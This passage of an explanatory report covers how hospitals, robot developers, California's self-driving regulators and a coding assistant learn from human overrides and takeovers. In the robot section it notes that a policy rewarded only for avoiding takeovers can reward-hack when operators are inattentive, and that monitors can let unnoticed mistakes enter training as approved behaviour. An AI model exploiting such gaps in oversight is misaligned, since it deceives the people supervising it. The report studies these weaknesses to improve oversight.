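This is some reason to think the loop is weaker in practice than the 2023 paper suggested. But the Toronto retraining was still a simulation, and its results were measured by AUC, which had stayed level in Adam's test while false alarms rose. False-alarm figures at CHARTwatch's own threshold would be more informative.

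Existing early warning systems may distort a hospital's data before the hospital installs its first learned model. *The early warning paradox* (Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from King's College Hospital in London to show how this can skew the evaluation of new models. If a nurse rescues a patient because of the old warning, a new model that also recognised the danger is marked wrong because the predicted outcome did not happen. Ellis and colleagues propose predicting when a patient enters a state of risk instead of predicting the final outcome.

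Even careful monitoring may not reveal whether a model is failing or succeeding. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) follows two models in live use at Vanderbilt, one of which predicted readmission within 30 days. In the last year of the study, readmissions seemed to be falling below the predicted number, which could mean either that care had improved or that the model had begun to overestimate risk.

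The other model predicted suicidal thoughts or attempts. To find one true case, staff would typically have had to screen 19 patients in the first year, but 136 from February 2021. The cause this time was clearly that the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients. The figure for the original group was still only 22, so retraining in response to the overall number would have been a mistake.

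### Recording treatment and removing altered cases

A hospital can begin by recording what staff did after each alert. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the patients whom predictions affect. The cost is mostly software and staff time, but according to the preprint, a hospital without such tracking would have to stop using its models until the tracking was in place.

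Even when engineers know who got treatment, they can't tell what would have happened without it, so they still have to decide what to do with the treated patients. Adam and colleagues had the best results when they dropped every patient the model had flagged from the new data. But those data then contain hardly any high-risk patients, who matter most, and the model has to learn about them from old records.

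Colacci and colleagues dropped only the flagged patients who stayed well, and report that this may help, but it could also overcorrect. In the example of 100 patients, it would remove 90 and leave the 10 who deteriorated, so the apparent risk in that group would be 100%. Only 30 of the 90 stayed well because of treatment, and the record doesn't show which 30.

Another option is to keep every patient in the retraining data and add a field that marks those whose treatment followed a prediction. In Vaid's simulations, models tended to rely too heavily on that field and did worse on later patients.

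### Withholding the prediction at random

The most direct way to learn the risk without alerts is to withhold them from a random group. Suppose a hospital flags 1,000 patients like those in the example and hides the alert for 100 of them, chosen at random. About 40 of the 100 will deteriorate, which gives an estimated risk of 40%, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 50%. A model retrained on this group would still score such patients above its threshold.

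Withholding alerts means that about 30 patients deteriorate when an alert would have saved them. A smaller control group would harm fewer patients, but the result might be inconclusive. With 20 patients, about six cases would be avoidable, and the interval would run from about 20% to 60%, barely clear of the threshold. Withholding alerts is easiest to justify when a model is new and nobody knows whether its alerts help. Once a trial has shown that they do, a permanent control group is much harder to defend.

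Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole wards or hospitals instead of patients, but such trials are expensive and can take years. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* warns that a model may be out of date by the time its trial ends. In 2016, for instance, new international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis, and models trained on the old definition have since performed erratically against the new one.

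Researchers usually evaluate a patient risk model on only the control group of a randomised trial, which wastes the data from treated patients. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2026) proposes including the treated patients, reweighted so that they resemble patients without the intervention. This led to better choices between models on both synthetic and real data. The method still requires a randomised trial.

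*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk* (2025) avoids randomisation by comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold. A patient with a risk of 19% gets no alert and one with 21% does, although the two are nearly the same. The paper adapts this comparison to models that engineers update during use, where the outcomes of earlier patients affect who gets treated later. No patient loses an alert for the study. But the comparison reveals little about patients far above the threshold, and it fails if staff can adjust a patient's data to trigger or avoid an alert.

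### Estimating the untreated outcome

Engineers can also try to estimate the untreated risk from ordinary records. They need overrides to do this, because patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed show what happens without the prompted treatment.

Suppose half of the 100 flagged patients are frail, with an untreated risk of 60%, and the other half have an untreated risk of 20%. The average is still 40%. Clinicians treat 40 of the frail patients and 10 of the others, and override the remaining alerts.

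| | Alerts overridden | Deteriorated | Patients each one stands for | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 10 of 50 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Not frail | 40 of 50 | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Total | 50 of 100 | 14 (28%) | – | 40 (40%) |

The raw rate among untreated patients is 28%, which is too low because clinicians tended to leave healthier patients untreated. Counting each untreated frail patient five times and each of the others 1.25 times restores the true rate of 40%. This method, inverse probability weighting, is one of several that Balcarcel and colleagues list for "prediction under intervention", which estimates a patient's outcome under a specified treatment.

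The calculation works here because the record includes frailty. If clinicians had judged frailty by eye without recording it, engineers could not have corrected the 28%. Like the corrections for missing bail outcomes, the method also fails if clinicians treat every frail patient. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore prefer to build these models on data from randomised trials, which brings back the drawbacks of withholding.

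Expert review can fill some of the gaps. Clinicians read a sample of charts and judge whether each patient would have deteriorated without treatment, much as doctors did in the cardiac arrest study. CHARTwatch's review of 100 alerts is a small version of this. Expert review takes up skilled people's time, and nobody can check the answers. Reviewers who know that a patient recovered may underestimate the danger, so they should ideally see only the part of the chart written before treatment began.

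### Leaving the model alone

Freezing the model stops contaminated outcomes from reaching it. In the example, the alert would keep firing at 40% and patients would stay protected. But freezing would not help the transplant patients whom the ECMO model excludes, and a frozen model gradually goes out of date. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) cites EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of heart surgery. It quickly became outdated as surgical results improved, but its successor did not appear for about 13 years.

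In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, researchers trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would be admitted, then ran it on visits from 2018 to 2023. Left unchanged, the model had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.893 when it was refitted every six months. Most of the unchanged model's decline came between 2020 and 2022. Refitting every three months brought no further gain.

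The model in that test did not influence anyone's care, so refitting carried no risk of contamination. Refitting raised AUC by about 2%, which is close to the largest drop that a single contaminated retraining would have caused at St. Michael's. The hospitals and tasks were different, but the comparison suggests that retraining without any correction could easily cancel its own benefit.

Most hospitals seem not to update their models. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 37 articles describing 56 models in clinical use and found that only seven, or 13%, had been updated. Four were recalibrated, two had predictors removed, and the article on the last didn't explain the method. Only one article gave the time between development and update, which was two years. The true share may be higher, since a hospital can update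 a model after the article about it appears.

Recalibration changes less than full retraining because it keeps the model's structure and only adjusts the predicted risks to match recorded outcomes, but that adjustment would be enough to turn the 40% in the example into 10%. Davis and colleagues note that the licence for a commercial model may forbid a hospital to recalibrate or retrain it. The hospital can then monitor the model's performance and switch it off, but has to wait for the vendor to change it.

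## Robots that learn from human takeovers

When a clinician dismisses an alert, the log seldom records what the software should have done instead, but a robot's log can record this in detail. If an operator takes control of a robot arm that seems about to drop a cup, the log contains the camera images, the robot's actions up to that moment, and the operator's movements, recorded many times a second. Engineers can train the robot directly on those movements. But because the operator took over, nobody learns whether the robot would have dropped the cup.

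These robots run on a policy, a program that takes in what the robot senses and outputs its next action. Records of mistakes and recoveries are especially useful for training policies because there are so few of them. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot training data, lists them among the signals that remain scarce. Data from real robots are also expensive because every hour takes up a robot and an operator, and someone has to reset the scene.

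### Why a robot drifts away from its demonstrations

The simplest way to train a policy is behavioural cloning. People demonstrate the task, and the policy learns to predict what they did from what the robot sensed. The demonstrations cover only the situations that a competent person gets into. Suppose a policy learns to steer from recordings of a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. A small steering error brings the car near the edge, and the recordings contain no examples of steering back from there. The next action is more likely to be wrong too, which would take the car even further from the situations in the recordings.

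Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Take a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and a policy that differs from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. Then:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost can reach 100, the cost of failing at every step. A policy that copies the expert correctly 99% of the time therefore has no useful guarantee.

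A robot that has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and never recovers from its first, loses about 37 steps of a 100-step task on average. This is the sum over all 100 steps of 1 − 0.99^t, the probability that it has made a mistake by step t. In a 200-step task it loses about 114 steps, roughly three times as many for a task only twice as long. If it recovered from each mistake immediately, it would lose an average of one step in 100 and two in 200.

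The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot runs this policy and gets into situations of its own making.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. Engineers add the new labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set and go back to step 2.

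After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies a better bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

The constant does not grow with T. The new term, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes every later action. With u = 1, ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 1 plus the constant. If a wrong action can take five steps to undo, u is 5 and the extra cost is at most 5 plus the constant.

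The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover quickly. If one slip can ruin the whole task, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T and the second bound is no better than the first. Also, ε in the first bound is the error rate in situations the expert encounters, while in the second it is the error rate in situations the robot's own policies reach, where 1% may be much harder to achieve.

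### Letting the operator decide when to take over

Step 3 is awkward for people, who rely on feeling the effect of what they do. An expert who labels steering while the robot drives is turning a wheel that has no effect. In another version of DAgger, control passes between the expert and the robot at random at every time step. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this feels to a human driver like a delay in the controls. Drivers may respond by changing how they steer, and the policy then learns the distorted behaviour.

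In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the operator watches the robot and takes sole control when it enters a situation that looks unsafe, then hands control back after the recovery. The method adds only the operator's actions during these recoveries to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a driving task that required a car to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from the same 10,000 labelled actions and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and departures from the road faster and more steadily than the other methods. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the robot had control more of the time. The researchers suspect that the apparent delay had begun to degrade the drivers' labels.

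They also used takeovers to measure risk. Their policy consisted of several neural networks, and they defined its doubt as how much the networks disagreed about what to do. They logged this doubt at every takeover and used the average over the last quarter of takeovers as a threshold above which engineers should not trust the policy.

HG-DAgger is unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and react in time. The operator may also see things that the robot's sensors miss. A correction based on those things resembles what Singh and colleagues call a context override, and may call for a better sensor instead of more training.

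### Learning from the moment of takeover

An operator may be good at noticing trouble but bad at getting out of it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid the situation.

RLIF uses reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to maximize reward. Engineers usually have to define the reward for each task, but RLIF gets it from the log. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the policy learns to avoid whatever leads to takeovers.

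Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated operators of varying skill. In one test, a two-legged figure had to learn to walk from an operator that could reach only about 20% of a good expert's score. HG-DAgger, which copies the operator's actions, reached 12% of the expert's score, while RLIF reached 103%.

That result depended on well-timed takeovers. The simulated operator usually took over when its own action was clearly better than the robot's, according to a separate estimate. When takeovers came at random, RLIF's score fell to 19%. The method also worked with a human operator, teaching a robot arm to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. The arm succeeded every time after six rounds, which took 20 minutes.

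A policy trained this way gets the same reward for making a mistake the operator overlooks as for doing the task well. An inattentive operator would therefore make reward hacking more likely.

*Value as Memory* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains robots on both takeovers and final outcomes. It treats the robot's actions before a takeover as a failed run, but also keeps the complete run, including the operator's rescue, with its final result. If the rescue succeeds, the robot's early steps count partly as a failure and partly as the start of a success, which is reasonable when only the last few seconds before the takeover went wrong. After several rounds with human corrections, the robots continued to learn from success or failure alone.

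### Treating silence as weak approval

Most of a robot's log covers periods when the operator did nothing. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system that uses these periods too. Sirius divides the log into four parts and changes how much each counts in training. The log shares in this example are invented, but the training shares follow the paper's rules.

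| Part of the log | Share of the log | Share in training | Weight of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Operator in control after a takeover | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot's last two seconds before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot running without a takeover | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |

Each type of data is weighted by its share of training divided by its share of the log. Corrections get the most weight because they come from situations that the robot can't handle. The two seconds before a takeover get zero weight, since the operator presumably objected to what the robot was doing. The rest of the robot's behaviour stays in the data because the operator allowed it while watching constantly, as the overseers did in the Atari experiment.

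Sirius raised success rates over the best earlier methods by 8% on two simulated tasks and by 27% on two real-robot tasks, including packing coffee pods. It performed best when corrections made up half of the training data, and worse when the researchers removed the special treatment of any one part of that data.

They also tested which runs to delete when storage is limited, and deleting those with the fewest takeovers first worked best. Training on 500 runs kept this way matched or beat training on all of them, more than 3,000 in one task, so a run with few takeovers seems to add little once the robot has many like it.

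### Whole runs or corrections alone

HG-DAgger discards the robot's own actions, while Sirius keeps most of them. *Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two choices on a mobile two-armed robot that had to fold a cardboard box and put a jacket on a hanger. The first policy learned from people doing the tasks with handheld, sensor-equipped grippers. An operator then corrected the robot in two rounds, each producing 60 successful runs per task. The scores give partial credit for completed stages and average the two tasks.

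| Training data | Before corrections | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations plus whole corrected runs | 6.82% | 50.68% | 79.77% |
| Demonstrations plus human segments only | 6.82% | 47.27% | 69.77% |

Most of the gain came from having corrections at all. Each round let the robot get further into the task, so the next round's corrections covered stages it had never reached.

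The ten-point advantage of whole runs is less certain, because each policy had only 20 trials per task. It may also be partly specific to this project. The grippers recorded how people moved but not how hard they pushed, so the robot's own segments supplied information that the demonstrations lacked. The whole runs also included the robot's mistakes just before each takeover. Removing these mistakes, as Sirius does, might have increased the advantage.

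*FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also keeps some of the robot's own behaviour in the training data. Half of every training batch comes from successful runs without a takeover, because a policy trained only on a handful of corrections fits those few moments too closely.

Their method also leaves the original policy unchanged. That policy turns random noise into an action, so the researchers work out which noise would have produced the operator's correction. They then train a small second model to supply that kind of noise in similar situations. With 50 additional runs per task, the method raised the average success rate on 12 simulated tasks by 25 percentage points. Other methods gained far less from the same kind of corrections, so the benefit of a takeover depends partly on which part of the system engineers change.

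### Using failures to choose which successes to imitate

All these methods need people to supply corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a way for robots to keep learning without new corrections. Researchers at Tsinghua University and two companies tested it on up to 96 two-armed robots. In the longest task, which takes two to three minutes, a robot puts a phone, its case, a charger, a cable and a manual into a box and closes the lid.

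The robots share one policy and learn in four steps:

1. Each robot attempts the task alone, and a person labels the attempt a success or a failure.
2. Successful attempts go into a shared store. From each failed attempt, the system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions, ending about a third of a second before the recording stops.
3. The system searches the store for the moments in successful attempts that look most like those seconds. It typically keeps the ten closest matches and adds about a second on either side.
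4. Training draws on the matching segments more often, and the updated policy goes back to the robots.

For example, if robots often fail while fitting the charger into its slot, the policy gets extra training on attempts in which a robot in a similar position succeeded, but it is never trained to imitate failed actions.

Success at phone packaging rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, as failures fell from 25 to 2 in 120 trials on two robots that had not supplied training data. Average success across five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%.

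The choice of which successes to imitate affected the results. In a test with 16 robots, the full method reached 86.7%, but a version that imitated successes at random fell from 79.2% to 64.2%. A robot's successes are mostly examples of what it can already do, and some are probably clumsy. With eight robots, even the full method made the policy worse, perhaps because the store held too few successes that matched the failures. Larger fleets also collected more data in total, so the study can't separate the benefit of more robots from the benefit of more attempts.

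People still did a lot of the work. Before this stage, the policy had learned from demonstrations and then from takeovers across the fleet, which together produced the 79.2%. During this stage, people labelled every attempt, watched for danger and reset the scene. But labelling an attempt only requires looking at the box, and the label is better ground truth than a takeover because it records what happened rather than what an operator feared would happen.

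By then, further corrections might have added little. Six people controlling the robots remotely packaged phones successfully 75% of the time, slightly less often than the policy had before this stage.

### Hesitation, bad timing and differences between operators

The first moments of a takeover are often poor training examples, because the operator may hesitate or jerk the controls while adjusting to the robot's position. The fleet researchers therefore discarded the beginning of each takeover. They also ignored the actions that the policy predicted worst in each training batch. They acknowledge that this second filter is riskier, because an action that the policy predicts poorly may be the correction the robot needs.

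Even a successful takeover can include wobbles, repeated grasps and detours. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares each corrected run with expert demonstrations and keeps only the runs that are similar enough and not much longer.

Late takeovers can leave mistakes in the training data. Sirius removes the two seconds before each takeover, or about 15 robot actions, because that was its operator's average reaction time. If another operator takes four seconds to react, the first two seconds of the mistake stay in the data as approved behaviour. When a takeover is needless, Sirius discards two seconds of good work, and RLIF penalises the robot for it.

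Operators also differ in skill and risk tolerance. Each Sirius task had a single operator, so the results may partly reflect that person's habits. In the fleet study, takeover training with one robot sometimes made the policy worse than it had been after demonstrations alone. The researchers think the policy may have adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's style.

As the robot improves during training, the operator may come to trust it and step in later, so a falling takeover rate can reflect a better robot or a more trusting operator. The Sirius study therefore also tested each policy without human help.

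### Supervising a growing fleet

Suppose each of 20 robots needs help 5% of the time, at independent moments. Helping them all would take all of one operator's time. Whenever one robot needed help, there would be a 62% chance that at least one other did too. If each robot needed help only 1% of the time, that chance would fall to 17%.

The fleet study suggests this limit affects learning. As more robots joined the takeover training, success levelled off on two tasks and declined on a third. This may be because people could not properly watch and correct so many robots, but the data also changed in other ways.

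Several groups are trying to automate the monitoring of robots. The system in *ARMADA* (2025) detects failures and calls a person to share control. After two rounds of training, its takeover rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, but ARMADA started with a higher rate and so had more room to improve. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) uses a monitor that predicts problems. After each round, the takeovers help retrain both the robot's policy and the monitor.

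If operators look only when an automatic monitor alerts them, a period without takeovers no longer indicates approval, because nobody was watching. Mistakes that the monitor misses could then enter the training data as good behaviour, and the next monitor would learn to miss them too.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) automates much of the correcting as well. When the robot struggles, a program can steer it back towards the path of a successful demonstration or run a scripted plan for the task. People had control 0.77% of the time, compared with 54.03% for an earlier method that relied on a human operator, and average success was 89.67%, compared with 83.67%. People did some of the work earlier instead, because the automatic corrections depend on demonstrations and task-specific plans.

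Too much help also keeps a robot from practising on its own. The system therefore withholds automatic help for short periods, which it lengthens if the robot copes. This shows what the robot can do unaided, much as withholding alerts from some patients shows their risk without treatment.

### Little evidence on training the operators

None of these robot studies reports a trial of operator training, even though their methods depend on operators who step in at the right moment and correct the robot well. Zou and colleagues try to reduce the skill required. They see the special equipment and training needed for remote control as an obstacle to wider use, so they let people draw a path on the camera image, mark a target or give a rough direction. A model turns this into a draft movement, which the robot's policy refines. After two or three rounds of learning from this guidance, the average number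 of interventions on three tasks fell from 2.86 to 1.60.

Takeover logs could also support training in the older skill. They record how quickly each operator reacts and how smoothly the first seconds go, so an instructor could see which operators need practice at the handover. For tasks that run in a simulator, the instructor could also restart a logged run from the moment of takeover, let the robot carry on alone and show the operator whether it would have failed.

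## Self-driving cars: California's disengagement reports

Robot developers mostly keep their takeover logs private. For more than a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report theirs, and many people treated the totals as a score.

The state legislature allowed road tests with a driver in 2012, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its first testing rules in 2014. Each company with a testing permit had to file a yearly report on its disengagements. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a switch out of automated mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. People often use the word for any switch out of automated mode, but companies did not have to report, for example, a driver switching to manual to park the car at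 the end of a run.

For each disengagement, the company reported who or what had initiated it, the type of road, and the cause in plain language. It also reported how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month.

### How a count became a ranking

News coverage ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement, which anyone could calculate from the reports. The DMV discouraged this, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out simulations, private roads, tests in other states and commercial service. The robotaxi company Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*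 (2026), but the disengagement reports did not include its commercial trips.

Even for test miles, the score depended on more than how well the car drove. Suppose a company tests its software for 100,000 miles and its drivers take control 100 times for safety, for a score of 1,000 miles per disengagement. If the company replays each takeover in simulation and reports only the 10 that prevented a collision, its score rises to 10,000. If it reports every takeover but tells drivers to step in at the first doubt, they might do so 400 times, and the score falls to 250. The highest of these scores is 40 times the lowest, with the same software. Moving the tests from city streets to a quiet freeway would also change the score.

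Replaying a takeover in simulation doesn't settle whether it should count. If the simulated car passes within an inch of a cyclist, there is no collision, but few people would call the takeover unnecessary.

A total also gives every disengagement the same weight. In October 2021, diagnostic software in a Pony.ai test car mistook a tiny rounding difference for an error in the car's location and shut down the automated driving. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. That shutdown counts as one disengagement, the same as an early, cautious takeover near a cyclist.

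The score could also make testing more dangerous. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which replies to public comments, a trade group called the Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned the department that counting disengagements could discourage safety drivers from stepping in. This is a strong objection, because a company can improve its miles per disengagement by having its drivers wait longer before stepping in.

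### What replaced the count

The DMV first planned, in April 2025, to collect more of these figures. Mondaq's *Californian autonomous vehicles get a revised regulatory load if new DMV law* reports that the proposal included monthly disengagement reports. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, objected that disengagements were not reliable indicators of safety. Aurora, another truck developer, warned of inconsistent reporting and public misinterpretation, and asked for objective measures presented alongside figures for human drivers. The RSI Coalition (2017) had raised a similar objection in comments on earlier draft rules, listing disengagement reporting among provisions unrelated to safe operation.

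The DMV relented in December 2025, and its new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. It says disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine interventions. The department describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of the autonomous mode, but the rule's wording was narrower. Some routine events may therefore have been reported because of how companies applied the rule, and a clearer definition might have excluded them and kept the rest.

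Companies now file several reports, depending on their type of permit. The schedule below comes from California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). All permit holders must also report collisions.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers after a system failure | Monthly | – | Quarterly, for cars that need a person ready to take over |
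| Immobilised vehicles | – | Monthly | Quarterly, for cars that need no such person |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | – |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

The first monthly reports were due from 26 August 2026, so there has been little time to learn whether they are more useful than the old ones.

A system failure, or in full a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", is a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its share of the driving. The company reports a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to such a failure. It gives the time, the place and the underlying cause, such as a software fault, the weather or another road user's actions.

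**Immobilised vehicles.** This report covers driverless cars that stop in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves them or drives them, on the spot or remotely. It fills a gap, since a driverless car has nobody on board to override it. The DMV had previously learned of such events from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The report includes how long each car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several cars stopped at once.

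**Hard braking** counts as an event if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, and is on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The DMV chose these thresholds partly to keep harmless braking out of the data.

The DMV also rejected a "strike system", proposed by some members of the public, that would have required a public hearing for any company with more than three accidents. It replied that a fixed number would be too rigid. The department can now respond to a problem by limiting a company's fleet size, area or hours, whereas its only formal options used to be suspending or revoking the permit.

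### What the new reports may miss

Suppose a test car drifts towards a cyclist and the driver takes over. The sensors and software worked as designed, but the software misjudged how much room the cyclist needed. If the company decides that this wasn't a malfunction, it doesn't report the takeover to the DMV, even though a series of such takeovers could be the earliest warning of a future crash.

San Francisco's transport agency raised this problem in a letter to the DMV before the rules became final, calling the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps even more problematic than "disengagement" (SFMTA, 2025). The DMV responded to concerns about consistency with a standard template with defined fields. The template can make reported events easier to compare, but it can't reveal events that a company left out. The DMV may also ask for details of any incident on a public road, but it has to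 know about the incident first.

Companies have a reason to define failure narrowly, because they must submit the previous year's failures when they apply to expand driverless testing, for example to new areas. The DMV has also had trouble with a company's account of a crash. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, then a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging.

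Companies also used judgement under the old rule, since they decided when safety had required a takeover. One clear advantage of the new rule is that a precautionary takeover no longer counts against the company, so drivers have less reason to hesitate. Companies now decide doubtful cases in an office after the drive, where a delay can't hurt anyone. The DMV could check those decisions by auditing a random sample of unreported takeovers.

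The descriptions in the old reports of why drivers took over can be informative even when the totals are a bad way to rank companies. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed the 2022 and 2023 disengagement reports to assess the limitations of current systems.

The other two reports also have gaps. SFMTA points out that almost no San Francisco streets except freeways have a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so the city where most of California's automated driving has taken place will probably produce no braking reports. Cars can kill pedestrians at lower speeds, and the agency asked the DMV to include any hard braking that involved a pedestrian or cyclist, but the DMV kept its threshold. Hard braking is also as ambiguous as an override, because it can be an excellent response to a sudden danger or the result of failing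 to anticipate one.

The agency also worried that a car waiting for remote help might not count as immobilised, however long it waited. If so, many of the stops during the December power cut would not appear in the new reports.

### What a developer keeps for itself

A yearly total of disengagements is of little use for improving a car. Engineers need the sensor data from around each event to find the cause and to train software on the data, as robot developers do with takeovers.

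A company can report no disengagements while privately collecting a large amount of driving data. Tesla told the DMV in a letter that it had no disengagements to report for 2017 because it had not tested any car on California's public roads in autonomous mode, as state law defined it. The letter, which Automotive Testing Technology International quotes at length, also describes data from billions of miles driven by customers. Hundreds of thousands of their cars ran new features in "shadow mode", in which the software works in the background without controlling the car. This let Tesla compare what the software would have done with what the driver did.

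Shadow mode shows where the software and the driver disagree without requiring an override, and it lets a company test unfinished software without putting it in control. But as in the bail cases, only the driver's choice has a recorded outcome. If the software would have braked and the driver didn't, the software may have been too cautious or the driver may have been lucky. After the first different action, the software would also have put the car in a different position on the road, so later choices are no longer comparable.

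Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, an undated document for owners, partly describes what its products now record. They record some data continuously and other data after a trigger "such as a collision, software failure, or service request". This list is not exhaustive and doesn't mention takeovers, so it is unclear whether a driver who grabs the wheel also triggers a recording. The data may be stored in the car, sent to Tesla's servers, or both. Owners choose whether to share data, which can include short video clips, for "Fleet Learning". Those who agree may differ from those who don't, so the clips may not represent all driving.

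Tesla owners can request their data and share it, but the company forbids recipients to use it to benchmark Tesla's proprietary features. Anyone could use California's public figures for comparison, but they were badly suited to it.

### Watching the test drivers

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the test driver had been looking at her phone and failed to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its test drivers. A camera in the car filmed the driver, but the NTSB found that supervisors rarely reviewed video from earlier trips to check whether drivers were paying attention. Uber had also stopped sending a second person in each car some months before the crash.

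A takeover log would not have revealed the problem. Drivers who look at their phones notice fewer dangers and take over less often, so their inattention improves the company's miles per disengagement until something goes wrong. To find out who needs retraining, supervisors have to watch a sample of drives in which nobody took over. The NTSB later discussed the importance of operator engagement again in *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles*, its comments on federal plans for self-driving trucks.

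California's new rules define the test driver's job more closely. The driver must monitor the surroundings, the vehicle's responses and the automated system's behaviour, and must be able to take over immediately. Since 2018, companies have had to choose test drivers with at least three years' driving experience and a good record, and train them to operate the vehicle.

The rules also cover two kinds of remote staff. A remote driver does some or all of the driving from elsewhere. A remote assistant gives the car information or a new goal, such as a different route, while the car keeps control. Companies must train both, and both must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency services.

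California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed an individual permit for both remote drivers and assistants. The final rules require one only for remote drivers, who also need three years with a licence and a clean driving record. The DMV dropped the permit for assistants because they do not drive and often change jobs. Assistants still need a driving licence.

The rules do not settle some conditions that could affect a remote driver's attention. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period, but the California State Assembly notes that remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit. A foreign licence is valid, so the work can take place outside the United States. SFMTA had asked how quickly a remote driver must respond when a car needs help. The rules set a 30-second limit for answering emergency services, but this does not apply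 to requests from the car.

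## Coding assistants trained on what users accept and reject

In shadow mode, a car company compares its software with a driver who never sees what the software would have done, whereas a coding assistant can show its proposal to the user and get an answer within seconds. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next change whenever they type or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the change as a suggestion, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers can override a suggestion by ignoring it, which takes no effort and doesn't record their reason, but they do this very often.

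### When a suggestion is worth showing

Wrong suggestions distract people, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer will do next. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, apparently used a filter to deal with this. Jackson and his co-authors cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that Copilot scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%.

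Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to hold back, using reinforcement learning. In the company's simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

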